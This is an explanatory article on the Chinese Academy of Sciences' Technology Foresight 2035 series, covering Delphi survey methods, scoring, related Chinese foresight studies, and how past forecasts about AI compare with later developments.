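# The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Technology Foresight 2035 studies and what they say about AI

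## What the Technology Foresight 2035 studies are and who made them

Technology Foresight 2035 (技术预见2035) is a series of Chinese books on the technologies that experts expect to matter to China by 2035. A project of the Institutes of Science and Development (CASISD), a policy think tank inside the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), funded the series. Several other Chinese studies have very similar titles, and some come from bodies with very similar names, so readers need to check which study a claim about "China's 2035 technology foresight" comes from.

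### Foresight, the Delphi survey and the technology topic

Technology foresight is the organised study of long-term technological change, done to help choose research priorities. Forecasters try to predict what will happen, while the people who run foresight exercises usually want to influence it as well. *Technology Foresight on China's Engineering Science and Technology to 2035* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a practice that has moved from predicting the future towards shaping it. *Navigating Expert-AI Synergy in Technology Foresight* (Yuan, 2025), a set of conference slides from the Chinese science ministry's think tank, lists among the aims of foresight "strategic priorities that reflect the will of the state" and lower resistance to new technology. A high rank in such a study therefore reflects both prediction and preference, which are hard to separate afterwards.

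Foresight studies usually use the Delphi survey, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed early in the Cold War. Japan began using it for national surveys in 1970 and has repeated them about every five years since. In the version Yuan describes, the organisers list candidate technologies, choose the experts and write a questionnaire. The experts answer, the organisers compile the statistics and send them back, and the experts answer again, knowing what the group thought. The organisers then test for consensus. The second round distinguishes Delphi from an ordinary poll because an expert with an unusual view can keep it or move towards the others. The final figures do not show whether the experts who moved had learned something or had only conformed.

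The experts rate technology topics, which are short statements of future technical achievements, each narrow enough for a specialist to put a date on it. "Energy" is far too broad, but white lighting from solid-state devices, which CAS put to its experts in the early 2000s, is about the right size. The experts typically judge how important each topic is, how far China trails the leading country and when the achievement will arrive. Wang and colleagues split that last question into three dates: the first success anywhere in the world, the first success in China, and widespread use in China. Anyone who reads that a technology will be ready "by 2035" needs to know which date is meant, since laboratory success and everyday use can be years apart. After the survey, the organisers select a small share of the topics as key topics, and most later citations repeat these.

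### CASISD and whom it advises

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS, 中国科学院) was founded in November 1949. According to the foreword of *2025高技术发展报告*, its report on high technology, the Communist Party leadership created the academy's Academic Divisions in 1955 to bring together the country's best scientists to advise on major decisions about science. Around the turn of the century, the academy began publishing three regular reports for government and the public. It now describes itself as a high-end national think tank for science and technology, so advising the state is part of its official role, alongside running laboratories.

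CASISD (中国科学院科技战略咨询研究院) does policy research within the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It mainly serves the academy's leadership and, through the academy, the government, but it also has private clients. *面向2030年的人与科技发展愿景研究* (冷, 李 and colleagues, 2021) sketched how people might live, work and stay healthy in 2030. Eleven of its thirteen authors were from CASISD and the other two were from the telecommunications company Huawei, which paid for the study under a consulting contract. CASISD staff also took part in the *2023 Technology Focus*, a review of recent technical advances that 李, 韩 and colleagues (2024) summarise in *《2023技术聚焦》折射新一轮科技革命与产业变革的形势及制高点*. CASISD's name on a document about future technology is therefore weak evidence that the document belongs to the 2035 series or that a government body asked for it, and the funding line is a better guide.

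### The series: project, authors and volumes

One volume, *中国生命健康2035技术预见* (2020), on life and health, has a full library record. Science Press in Beijing published the 336-page book (ISBN 978-7-03-065289-8). The record lists two collective authors, the academy's Center for Innovation and Development (中国科学院创新发展研究中心) and a research group on foresight in life and health. It lists CASISD as the funder, through a "major consulting project" titled 支撑创新驱动转型关键领域技术预见与发展战略研究, or roughly "technology foresight and development strategy in key fields that support an innovation-driven transition". Calling the book "a CASISD study" is therefore shorthand, since CASISD funded it but is not listed as an author.

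The cataloguer seems to have mistakenly written 技术 (technology) instead of 科技 (science and technology) in the name of the funder, CASISD. An exact search for the correct name will miss the record.

The book divides life and health into 12 subfields, including chronic and infectious disease, drug development, regenerative medicine, mental health and biosafety. One subfield covers artificial intelligence and smart medicine. Chinese experts assessed 162 technology topics across the subfields, and the authors selected 20 as key topics. The catalogue abstract refers to expert judgement but not to the Delphi method. CAS used Delphi in its previous study, so it is a reasonable guess that it did so here too. The only firm date is the publication year, 2020, so the experts' views are at least that old.

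The series title on the record and the plural "key fields" in the project's name suggest that the organisers planned more than one book, but only the health volume has confirmed details. A reader interested in AI would most want a volume on information technology, and the existence of one is unconfirmed. Anyone who finds a citation to such a volume can check for an ISBN and a matching catalogue entry before relying on it. The English title would not help identify it, because the health volume's English title, *Technology foresight towards 2035 in China*, does not mention health and would fit any other book in the series equally well.

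It is also unclear who led the project, because the record names no individuals. Mu Rongping and Chen Kaihua are plausible candidates based on their careers. Mu has worked on innovation policy and technology foresight for more than thirty years and once directed the academy's Institute of Policy and Management, according to *Rongping Mu*, a biographical page from the publisher Elsevier. Chen is first author of the lead article in a special issue of the Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) on foresight in information technology for public governance, which includes papers on uses such as courts and emergency management. Nothing in the record confirms that either man had a role in the 2035 series or that the special issue is linked to it.

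### The earlier study towards 2020

CAS had done technology foresight before, and the design of its first study is better documented. Wang and colleagues date the start of the academy's programme to 2003. *中国における技術予測* (2006), a report by NISTEP, the Japanese government's institute for science policy, describes the method. CAS researchers first asked what a moderately prosperous China would look like in 2020 and arrived at six visions: a globalised society, an industrialised one, an information society, an urbanised one, a recycling society and a consumer society. They then surveyed experts about technology, mainly using the Delphi method.

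The survey first covered four fields: information, communications and electronics; energy; materials science; and biology and medicines. When NISTEP's report came out in March 2006, work was under way on four more: manufacturing, resources and environment, chemistry and chemical engineering, and space. This fits the account of Wang and colleagues, who report that work was completed in 2005 and again in 2008. The experts also compared countries, ranking the United States first in most technologies and Japan first in a few, including hybrid cars and the treatment of city waste with microbes.

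The catalogue record gives limited evidence that the 2035 series, which has the same parent body and a similar name, follows this design. Like the 2020 study, the series is divided into fields and topics and uses expert judgement. But the abstract of the health volume does not mention visions of society, so without further evidence, that step can be attributed only to the 2020 study.

### Four works that resemble the series

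The Chinese Academy of Sciences' studies are most likely to be confused with the 2035 survey of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), a separate academy that ran the work jointly with the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the state's main funder of basic research. Wang and colleagues report two Delphi rounds, in the autumn of 2015 and the early summer of 2016, on more than 800 items in 11 fields. The organisers left a long gap between rounds so that specialists could study the disputed items. The survey produced lists of 100 key, 50 common and 20 disruptive technologies, where "common" means useful across many fields and "disruptive" means likely to displace existing ones.

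One paper from this project covers the same field as the missing CASISD volume. 安, 李 and colleagues (2017) report the results for information and electronics in *中国工程科技信息与电子领域2035技术预见研究*, whose title shares the phrase 2035技术预见 with the health book. A loose reference to "the 2035 foresight on information technology" may well mean this paper. The grant numbers show which project a paper belongs to. *Technology Foresight on China’s Engineering Science and Technology to 2035* lists 2015-ZD-14 from CAE and L1524023 from the foundation. CAE has since repeated the study with a 2040 horizon, which 周, 张 and colleagues (2024) describe in *中国工程科技2040技术预见方法体系及其应用*.

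The science ministry runs its own programme through the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED), which is separate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences despite the similar English name. CASTED began its fifth national survey in 2013. About 31,000 experts took part, according to the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2016), and a Delphi survey with 16 supporting methods, including patent analysis, cut 2,087 candidates to 280 technologies in 14 fields. *10年后，科技与你这样相遇* (陈, 2016), a report in *Science and Technology Daily*, gives the final selection as 100 key technologies and looks only ten years ahead. The programme's Chinese name uses 预测 (forecast), where CASISD and CAE use 预见 (foresight).

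These surveys have different sponsors but are not fully independent. CAE built its first list of candidate technologies largely from existing exercises, especially the ministry's latest list. If a technology ranks high in both surveys, part of the agreement may come from the shared starting list.

CAS itself helped produce another set of studies that is easily confused with Technology Foresight 2035. In 2019 the academy and the National Natural Science Foundation launched 38 strategy studies, which became 38 books: a general volume, 18 on scientific disciplines and 19 on frontier fields. According to the general volume, *中国学科及前沿领域2035发展战略总论* by 郑, 杜 and colleagues, more than 400 academicians (members of China's national academies) and 3,000 other experts took part. CASISD supplied one of the four teams that wrote that volume, which adds to the confusion. The series includes a book on information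 science, 中国科学院's *中国信息科学2035发展战略*. A writing group under the academician Liu Ming drafted it, circulated it for comment over two years and settled on 15 priority directions. The book presents the group's arguments and recommendations about where research should go, and it should not be cited as the result of a Delphi survey.

The newest of the four is "Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049", released in December 2025 at a scientists' forum in Tengchong, Yunnan province. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, called it China's first comprehensive effort to outline long-term technological prospects, but the CAS programme of 2003, if it counts, came more than twenty years earlier. The report's longer horizon was not new either, since CAS had already looked as far as 2050 in works such as Lu and Li (2015), in *Information Science & Technology in China*. The forum's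 centre produced the 2049 report with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the research arms of Huawei, China Mobile, Tencent and a state power company. According to CGTN, scientists and industry experts held discussions for a year and arrived at ten visions, including superintelligent AI and commercial fusion power.

For a citation in Chinese, the wording of the title and one further detail are usually enough to tell the works apart.

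| Work | Wording to look for | Detail that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| CASISD-funded 2035 series | 2035技术预见, with series title 技术预见2035 | 中国科学院创新发展研究中心 as author; Science Press |
| CAE 2035 survey | 中国工程科技 … 2035技术预见 | Grants 2015-ZD-14 and L1524023; often an article in 中国工程科学 |
| CASTED national survey | 国家技术预测, with a number such as 第五次 (fifth) | 中国科学技术发展战略研究院 or the science ministry as the responsible body |
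| 38-volume strategy series | 2035发展战略 | Series title 中国学科及前沿领域2035发展战略丛书 |
| 2049 visions report | The year 2049 | Tengchong Scientists Forum; December 2025 |

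## How the expert survey produces a ranked list of technologies

A technology's rank depends on which topics the organisers listed, whom they asked and how they averaged the answers. For the CASISD-funded series, the questionnaire, the formulas and the use of Delphi are all unconfirmed. The closest evidence is the CAS survey towards 2020, run by the academy's Institute of Policy and Management. CASISD grew out of that institute in January 2016, according to Mu's (2017) training slides, *Foresight for Policymaking*. Mu signed the slides as director-general of the Center for Innovation and Development, which is listed in the library record as an author of the health volume. He also described a later CAS project, looking to 2030, that ran two Delphi rounds across nine domains, including health care and information technology. This makes it more likely that the 2035 series also used Delphi. The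 CAE has published its procedure in much more detail, but CASISD may not have followed it.

### From a field to a list of topics

The organisers first divide each field into subfields. *Technology Foresight surveys in China* (Tsujino and Yokoo, 2006) reports that the CAS survey towards 2020 had 32 subfields and 409 topics in its first four fields. Information, communications and electronics had 150 of the topics and energy had 72, so information technology had about twice as many chances as energy to appear on an overall list.

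Dividing a survey by discipline makes it easy to find qualified experts but can miss technologies that span disciplines. Dividing it by problem, such as clean water, captures those technologies but leaves experts rating some they only partly understand. For the CAE's 2035 survey, Wang and colleagues covered the main engineering disciplines and added cross-disciplinary topics, for a total of 98 subfields. A division is poor if one technology appears in two subfields with different scores, or if the next survey has to reorganize the subfields. Zhou and colleagues report that, before the 2040 study, specialists who reviewed the CAE's 2035 structure wanted changes to about 30% of the subfields.

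The organisers then draft the topics, either by collecting proposals widely or by starting from existing lists. According to Mu, CASTED gathered more than 10,000 technologies for its fifth survey before settling on 2,087 candidates. A wide search is less likely to miss something, but the organisers have to merge or discard thousands of proposals, and the final scores don't show those decisions. The CAE had too little time for this, so it relied on existing lists and repeated their omissions. Its staff checked the draft against counts of papers and patents, particularly in robotics and 3D printing.

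When a topic is worded vaguely, two experts can also give different dates because they have different achievements in mind. Johnston (2005), in *Technology Planning in Major Asian Countries*, a report for an Australian government working group, observed that Japan and Korea could specify future technologies in more detail than China or India, down to measurable technical and market achievements. He thought this made their results more precise and reliable.

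Even a good list of topics goes out of date quickly. The CAE's reviewers judged that about 17% of the 2035 topics should be left out of the next list and that about another 20% needed new content or targets. 周 and colleagues also compared Japan's tenth and eleventh surveys, about four years apart, and found that roughly 45% of the topics had changed. In the field that covers information technology, the figure was 60.7%.

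### Whom the organisers ask, and what

The CAE began its 2035 survey with nearly 8,000 experts and added about 2,000 through online recommendation. In the second round, 44% of respondents came from universities, 32% from research institutes, and about a quarter from business and government combined. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that companies needed more encouragement to take part. Academic scientists know what is technically possible but are less likely than company engineers to know what it will cost and who will buy it. A survey with too few engineers could therefore give dates for widespread use that are too early.

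The CAS survey towards 2020 listed 268 subfield experts and 975 respondents, and very few people were in both groups. The subfield experts probably drafted the topics, in which case few respondents were scoring their own proposals.

CAS and the CAE asked similar questions about each topic:

| Question | CAS survey towards 2020 | CAE survey towards 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's own familiarity | Four levels, from "very well informed" to "not informed" | A self-rating, which sets the weight of the expert's answers |
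| Importance | Four levels, for economic growth, quality of life and national security | Three questions on the technology itself (core role, breadth of use, disruptiveness) and two on its application (economy; society and national security) |
| Realisation time | Expected date, and whether success is likely at all | Expected dates, for the world and for China |
| China's level | Leads, close to or trails the world; also the leading countries | Research level; also the leading country |
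| Obstacles | Six, including funding, staff and regulation | Ten, including ethical risk and foreign restrictions |

The CAE cut its questionnaire from 14 questions to 12 after finding some redundant. A longer questionnaire gives the organisers more to analyse, but busy experts may abandon it or answer carelessly. The science ministry's early surveys had 17 questions, including one on national security. Tsujino and Yokoo found that the ministry's reports left out the answers to that question, so a published ranking can omit something the organisers know.

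Experts who don't know the answer can distort an average by guessing. Japan's national survey offers a "don't know" option for importance (NISTEP, 2019). The CAE instead discards answers from people who call themselves unfamiliar with a topic. In its 2035 survey, only 1% called themselves unfamiliar, 56% chose "familiar" or "very familiar", and about 43% fell in between. Errors in predicted dates take much longer to show up. Japan's organisers have checked their first seven surveys, and 周 and colleagues give realisation rates of 62% to 73%.

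### The second round and who answers it

For the second round, the organisers can return to the same people or invite new ones. Japan's organisers went back to the same people in 2019 and kept 5,352 of 6,697 respondents. The CAE invited more people to the second round of its 2040 survey than to the first:

| CAE survey towards 2040 | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Experts invited | 7,025 | 9,839 |
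| Experts who answered | 2,362 | 2,925 |
| Participation | 33.6% | 29.7% |
| Topics | 897 | 922 |
| Topic questionnaires returned | 24,583 | 26,907 |

At least 563 of the second-round respondents must have been new. New respondents broaden the survey, but they also make it unclear whether a score changed between rounds because experts changed their minds or because the group changed. The organisers could find out by comparing the answers of only the people who took part in both rounds.

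The last row of the table counts a separate questionnaire for each topic a person rated, so one person can be counted several times. The average topic in the second round had about 29 ratings. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, an invented but plausible figure, the average of 29 ratings would have a standard error of nearly 4 points. A gap of 2 or 3 points between two topics could then easily be due to chance.

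Participation in a Chinese survey published in 2004 is harder to determine. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2004), in *Technology foresight and critical technology selection in China*, invited more than 1,300 experts to rate 222 topics in information technology, life science and new materials. They report that 46.8% of respondents filled in the second-round questionnaire. All four authors worked at a research centre of the science ministry, so this was not a CAS survey, although CAS was running its own at about the same time.

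The 46.8% may be a share of the people the organisers contacted again. It is probably not a share of everyone invited, because that would be more than 600 people, and Tsujino and Yokoo count only 130 to 180 second-round respondents per field, or at most 540 in three fields.

The ministry later surveyed three more fields. Gong and Cheng (2010), in *China's technology foresight*, report about 1,000 second-round respondents across all six fields, close to Tsujino and Yokoo's 929. Johnston reports 5,200 experts and a 38% response rate, which gives nearly 2,000 replies and probably combines both rounds. He also gives 218 topics for the first survey, but his total of 483 for both surveys adds up only if the first had 222.

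### From answers to a score

CAS published the order of importance for its 2020 survey without the calculation, and in most cases only the top ten topics. Tsujino and Yokoo do describe the ingredients: CAS combined each expert's rating with that expert's familiarity. The CAE also weights by familiarity. In its general form, such an index is a weighted average:

importance index = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ sum of weights

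The weight rises with familiarity, though 周 and colleagues do not say by how much. An invented example shows why it matters. Ten specialists and 40 other experts rate two topics out of 100:

| Invented topic | 10 specialists | 40 others | Everyone counted once | Specialists counted four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 66 | 75 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 74 | 72.5 |

With equal weights, topic A scores (10 × 90 + 40 × 60) ÷ 50 = 66 and ranks below B. If each specialist's answer counts four times, A scores (40 × 90 + 40 × 60) ÷ 80 = 75 and ranks above B. The topics tie when each specialist's answer counts three times. The answers are the same in all three cases, so the ranking here depends entirely on the weight given to specialists, which readers of these studies usually cannot see.

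Specialists know more about a topic, but they may also favour it because their grants and careers depend on it. A's 90 could reflect knowledge or self-interest, and the ratings alone cannot separate the two. The CAE's organisers analysed experts' preferences in the 2035 data and adjusted the weights for 2040 to address this problem. Drawing experts from different institutions and letting a wider panel make the final choice also help, but none of these measures removes the bias. Publishing weighted and unweighted ranks side by side would at least show which topics' positions depend on the weighting.

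The organisers also have to combine several kinds of importance. CAS used the root of the sum of squares:

overall importance = √(economic growth² + quality of life² + national security²)

This favours topics with uneven scores. A hypothetical topic that scores 50 on all three gets about 87, while one that scores 90, 30 and 30 gets about 99, although a simple average would give both 50. The method suits a government looking for technologies that are outstanding in one respect.

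The CAE calculates a separate composite score for each of its lists. All the scores include the importance of a technology's application. The score for key technologies combines this with the technology's core role, the score for common technologies with its breadth of use, and the score for disruptive technologies with its disruptiveness. A radically new technology with no obvious use may therefore rank low even on the disruptive list.

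For China's research level, CAS gave 1 point for each answer of "leads the world", 0.5 for "close to world level" and 0 for "trails the world", then averaged the points. A score of 0.5 can mean that all the experts think China is close to world level, or that they seriously disagree, with half saying it leads and half saying it trails.

Practitioners have tried to keep disagreement visible. The CAE's long gap between rounds served this purpose, and 陈 reported that CASTED's fifth survey produced a separate forecast of "non-consensus" technologies for the first time. The separate forecast is the better approach because it shows policymakers where experts disagree. Readers who have only the main ranking would still need the spread of answers for each topic to see the disputes.

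### How a panel chooses the key topics

Survey scores alone do not usually determine the final list. The organisers could take the highest-scoring topics, which is transparent but treats tiny differences in score as meaningful and may produce several near-duplicates. A panel can merge overlapping topics and correct obvious mistakes, but it can also bring back the preferences that the survey was meant to dilute.

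For the 2004 survey, Yang and colleagues selected 21 critical technologies. Each combined several of the original topics, so no respondent had rated any of the 21 as a single item. Mu lists the explicit criteria that CASTED's panel used for its fifth survey. A key technology had to be at the scientific frontier or central to global competition, offer China a chance to lead, bring large economic, social or environmental benefits, and be ready to develop or industrialise within ten years. The last criterion would exclude a technology that experts considered vital but 15 years away.

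Comparing the final list with the survey ranks shows how much a panel has changed the order. For a companion report in 2005, CAS chose 44 themes as the most important and asked experts to write about them. Tsujino and Yokoo compared these themes with the survey results and found that more than a dozen had ranked 100th or lower. CAS may have had good reasons for choosing them, but the reasons can't be found in the ranks. Two of the 44 themes, including brain-like artificial intelligence, had not been in the survey.

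### Topics that nobody wrote down

Experts can rate only the technologies on the list. Johnston said of the ministry's surveys that if the organisers leave out a critical question, the answers will give no insight into it. High participation and careful weighting do not make up for the omission.

The usual remedy is to let respondents add to the list. The CAE asked them for important directions it had missed and used their suggestions to revise the topics between rounds. But experts rate a topic added after the first round only once, with no earlier group answer to react to. In *Research on Technology Foresight Method Based on Intelligent Convergence*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences note that researchers increasingly question Delphi. They propose putting many topics before experts in an open online community, where moderators would guide the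 discussion.

AI tools can also search for missing topics. For its 2040 survey, the CAE had algorithms suggest candidates from a database of future technologies, and experts then refined them. In his 2025 slides for CASTED, Yuan argues for combining algorithms and experts more widely. He writes that traditional foresight is slow, scatters information across departments, handles large volumes of data poorly and depends on personal opinion. AI could scan papers and patents for weak signals, find where technologies are converging and simulate the effects of different technical choices.

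Yuan still wants experts to make the judgements, because they understand how a technology works and what problem it is meant to solve. He finds it "almost unimaginable" to judge new technologies by quantitative methods alone. Large datasets contain misleading noise, and the systems are expensive to run. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for a model's bad choice if the choice cannot be explained.

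This division of labour is sensible for the topic list, because a poor suggestion wastes only a minute of an expert's time and a good one may fill a serious gap. But Yuan presents no trial in which AI-assisted lists did better than ordinary ones. A tool that searches papers and patents also tends to find already published work, so it may miss the same early ideas that a committee would.

Other organisers have given AI a larger role. The World Economic Forum's *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2026* (2026) replaced the expert survey of previous years with nominations from large language models. The publisher Frontiers used three models to generate up to ten nominations for each of eight academic fields and 13 industry sectors, and had the models check one another. This is much faster than two rounds of a Delphi survey, but models trained on similar text may share blind spots, so their agreement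 may be weaker evidence than it seems.

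## What the studies say about AI and how it has held up

The only confirmed coverage of AI in the 2035 series is in the health volume, where artificial intelligence and smart medicine is one of 12 subfields. The topics in that subfield, their dates and China's estimated level are all unconfirmed. The forecasts that readers can test come from other Chinese studies, mainly a roadmap to 2050 that CAS published in 2009.

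### AI in the health volume

The catalogue record for the volume by 中国科学院创新发展研究中心 gives totals only for the whole book. An even split would put 13 or 14 of the 162 topics in each subfield, and one or two of the 20 key topics. The actual split may be uneven, so the AI subfield may have several key topics or none. Other subfields may also include topics that use AI, such as software that proposes molecules in drug development or reads scans in medical equipment. Counting only the AI subfield could therefore underestimate how much AI is in the book.

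According to the abstract, the experts judged the trends and prospects of all 162 topics, and the book describes the outlook for 20 selected topics. The book probably includes realisation times, since CAS asked for them in its survey towards 2020, but the abstract gives none. It would help to check the printed copy for the exact wording of each AI topic and whether any date refers to a first success or to widespread use. Librarians filed the book under health care and technological forecasting, so a subject search for AI will miss it.

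The abstract mentions key topics but no disruptive ones. A claim that "China's 2035 foresight" named AI a disruptive technology may come from the CAE, which did publish a list of disruptive technologies. The CAE's results can't replace a missing CASISD volume on information technology, because different experts rated a different set of topics.

### What the engineering academy's experts chose

For comparison, the CAE survey shows what a large group of Chinese experts thought about information technology in 2015 and 2016. *Technology Foresight on China’s Information and Electronics Engineering Science and Technology* (An, Li and colleagues, 2017), the English version of the paper by 安, 李 and colleagues, lists three key technologies: big data, advanced computing, and a network that links satellites with ground systems. It lists the same three as common technologies and only big data as disruptive.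 AI does not appear by name on any of the lists.

A technology counted as key only if it ranked in the top five of 39 for both its own importance and the importance of its application. An and colleagues preferred this rule to a combined score because they wanted only the most prominent items. An AI topic that ranked sixth on both measures would therefore not have been selected.

The ranks also moved a great deal between the two rounds:

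| Technology in the CAE survey | Importance of the technology, first and second round | Importance of its application, first and second round |
|---|---|---|
| Big data | 21st, then 1st | 7th, then 1st |
| Advanced computing | 2nd, then 2nd | 2nd, then 2nd |
| Satellite and ground network | First-round rank not given; top five in the second | 18th, then 3rd |
| New functional materials and devices | 4th, then 3rd | Outside the top five in the second round |
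| Global remote sensing, navigation and communication | Outside the top five in the second round | 5th, then 4th |

Big data's rise between rounds may reflect changes to the topic list as well as changes in expert opinion. The organisers cut the list from 51 topics to 39 by splitting, renaming and merging items. They divided a topic on intelligent information services and information assurance among other topics. A topic that absorbs parts of others may score higher simply because it covers more.

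The satellite network's research-level score rose by nine points, or a third. An and colleagues link the rise to the national internet strategy and the launch of major state projects. In that case, the experts were partly reacting to what the government had already decided to fund.

The predicted dates also shifted between survey rounds. Second-round experts expected advanced computing four or five years sooner than first-round experts did, but expected big data later because they saw more obstacles. These are large changes for a survey covering only the next 20 years, especially since the rounds were less than a year apart.

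In March 2016, between the two rounds, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AI still did not make the final selection. "Big data" may have covered some of what people would now call AI, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean that the experts thought little of it.

### Later work from CASISD and its circle

AI is much more prominent in two later publications, although neither is confirmed as part of the 2035 series. One is the October 2025 special issue of the Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences on information technology for public governance. Its five papers cover method, courts, emergency management, the governance of online society, and data management.

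In their paper on method, Chen Kaihua and colleagues start from the situations in which officials would use a technology. They propose five steps: setting out a vision, choosing concrete scenarios, assessing them from several angles, breaking them down into the technologies they require, and comparing China with other countries. The paper on emergency management, from Nanjing and Beihang universities, applies a similar approach to five typical scenarios, using questionnaires and several rounds of expert interviews.

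In a hypothetical example, a panel might start with a flood, ask what officials need to know in the first hour, and then work back to the sensors, forecasting models and communications that would provide that information. This should produce more useful topics than asking whether "AI for emergencies" is important, because experts can say what the system has to do and who would use it.

The approach is weaker for general-purpose technologies. A language model might help a little in all five emergency scenarios without being the most important technology in any of them. Scenarios also tend to reflect needs that people already recognise. In 2018, few officials would have described a need that clearly called for a chatbot trained on much of the internet.

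Chen and colleagues want governments to repeat this kind of foresight periodically because information technology changes quickly. Their abstract gives no realisation dates. Safety comes up mainly as public safety. The emergency paper covers the move from response to prevention, and the paper on online society uses a "system security perspective". The Chinese word 安全 can mean either safety or security, so translations need care. None of the five titles mentions the risk that an AI system might act in ways its developers did not intend.

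The second publication is a CASISD blue book on future industries, released on 26 May 2026. Xinhua's *China issues blue book analyzing future industries' sci-tech innovation, development* (2026) names five of its 12 areas: general artificial intelligence, embodied intelligence, quantum information, biomanufacturing and fusion energy. General AI usually means a system that can handle a wide range of tasks, and embodied intelligence means AI that controls robots or other physical machines. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the same account, so the two reports count as one source.

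For each area, the CASISD team describes a technological roadmap, the competition and a route to industrial production. The news account mentions no expert survey, so the areas may not have been chosen by a Delphi ranking. It also gives no dates and doesn't mention AI safety, although a book of roadmaps may well cover both.

The team describes the growth of future industries as non-linear and emergent, and argues that research, technical breakthroughs, capital and institutions have to advance together. This is a reasonable view of AI, but it makes a single realisation date harder to defend. If general AI depends on several conditions being met together, planners would learn more from a list of those conditions than from a predicted year.

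### Testing the forecasts against events

AI in medicine has advanced enough since 2020 that some of the health volume's topics should already be testable. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases where both had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

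If the health volume has a topic on AI diagnosis, this result would be good evidence of technical success somewhere in the world. It would not settle the date for China, since Microsoft is an American company. It would be even weaker evidence of widespread use, because the system worked on simulated cases and hospitals would still have to adopt it. The result could therefore suggest that the forecast date for technical success worldwide was too late, without testing the date for widespread use.

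The CAS roadmap for information technology can be checked more fully. An expert group led by the computer scientist Li Guojie published it in Chinese in 2009, and Lu and Li is the English edition. In *Artificial intelligence driven information technology system restructuring and reconstruction*, Hong (2025) compared the predictions in the roadmap and a 2013 follow-up with what had happened.

The most important prediction was about timing. According to the roadmap, researchers had completed most of the basic theory of information technology before the end of the 1960s. Based on the idea that economies and technologies develop in long waves, it predicted a new peak of fundamental innovation in the 2020s and 2030s. It also predicted that the next mainstream technology would gradually become clear after 2020, and that 2020 to 2035 would be a period of sweeping change.

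Hong thinks the rapid progress of AI confirms this, and he has a good case on timing. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, soon after the period of change was due to begin. But a 15-year window is wide, and one success does not show that long waves are a reliable way to forecast technology.

The roadmap's account of how these advances would come about has held up less well. The roadmap predicted that breakthroughs in network science and intelligence science would come first and make much larger technical advances possible in the second half of the century. Hong points out that the transformer built on decades of basic research on neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton and others. But he also calls deep learning a black box that still needs a scientific explanation, and he expects technology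 to be the main driver of information science over the next decade. Engineers got deep learning to work before scientists could fully explain it, which is nearly the reverse of the order the roadmap predicted.

Hong's other checks are easier to pass:

| Prediction in the roadmap | Hong's evidence | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| People, computers and physical objects will become closely integrated | Mobile internet, networked sensors, and a second patient with a Neuralink brain implant in July 2024 | No agreed level of integration would count as success or failure |
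| Computing will swing between central and dispersed systems about every 20 years | Personal computers that run small AI models could reduce dependence on the cloud | Hong also expects linked clouds and supercomputers to grow, so either direction fits |
| Chips will advance through smaller circuits, new ways of combining components, and alternatives to standard silicon technology | Wafer-sized chips, chips assembled from smaller modules, and carbon-nanotube processors | The three routes cover almost any advance in chips |
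| Software could begin to improve exponentially, as chips did under Moore's law | AI tools save engineers 20–30% of their time and generate over a quarter of Google's new code | A one-time saving is not a rate of growth |

Later data give the software prediction a better test. "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's AI agents completed, without help, research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. A doubling in seven months is much closer to what the roadmap meant than a time saving of 20–30%. It still isn't a law, because a success rate cannot pass 100% and OpenAI measured only its own research tasks.

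Hong also had a personal interest in the result. He belonged to the roadmap's expert group, and he thanks its leader, Li Guojie, for advice on the review. He picks out "some important judgements" that matched events and reports no clear failures. His review is useful as an insider's explanation of what the group meant, but it can't give a hit rate like Japan's, which also counts topics that did not come true.

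Hong's article also includes his own forecasts, several of which soon became outdated. In January 2025 he wrote that the development of GPT-5, OpenAI's next model, had run into obstacles. He also thought that the scaling law for text, the pattern by which models improve predictably with more data and computing power, might have reached its limit. As a warning of a long slowdown, this was wrong, since OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and had moved on to GPT-6.2 by November 2026 (OpenAI, November 2026, "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol").

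Hong was more accurate about where progress would come from. He saw promise in OpenAI's o1, a model that uses more computing power to reason before it answers, and in agents that extend what a model can do. "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. This fits his suspicion that more data and larger training runs would not be enough, although Anthropic still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

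Hong also expected AI to drive mathematical discovery. According to "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (djbinder, December 2026), mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months of 2026. Hong was right about the direction, but his timing can't be assessed because his article gave no date.

His view of artificial general intelligence is harder to test because readers could find support in the article for either a fast or a slow arrival. In one passage he puts it "some distance" away and expects fundamental inventions, comparable to the computer and the integrated circuit, after another 10 to 20 years of work. In another he writes that models combining text with images and other data have brought it to a "critical point".

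### Whether any list foresaw large language models

None of these documented forecasts named large language models before they appeared. The 2009 roadmap came closest with "intelligence science", but that term is broad enough to include almost any advance in AI. Hong claims only that the roadmap anticipated the period of change.

The CAE's experts could be judged more generously. Big data and advanced computing turned out to be two of the main inputs to language models, and a government that invested in both after 2016 would have been better prepared to build such models. But both are also used in weather forecasting, online advertising and much else, so identifying them as useful foundations doesn't show that the experts foresaw what engineers would build on them.

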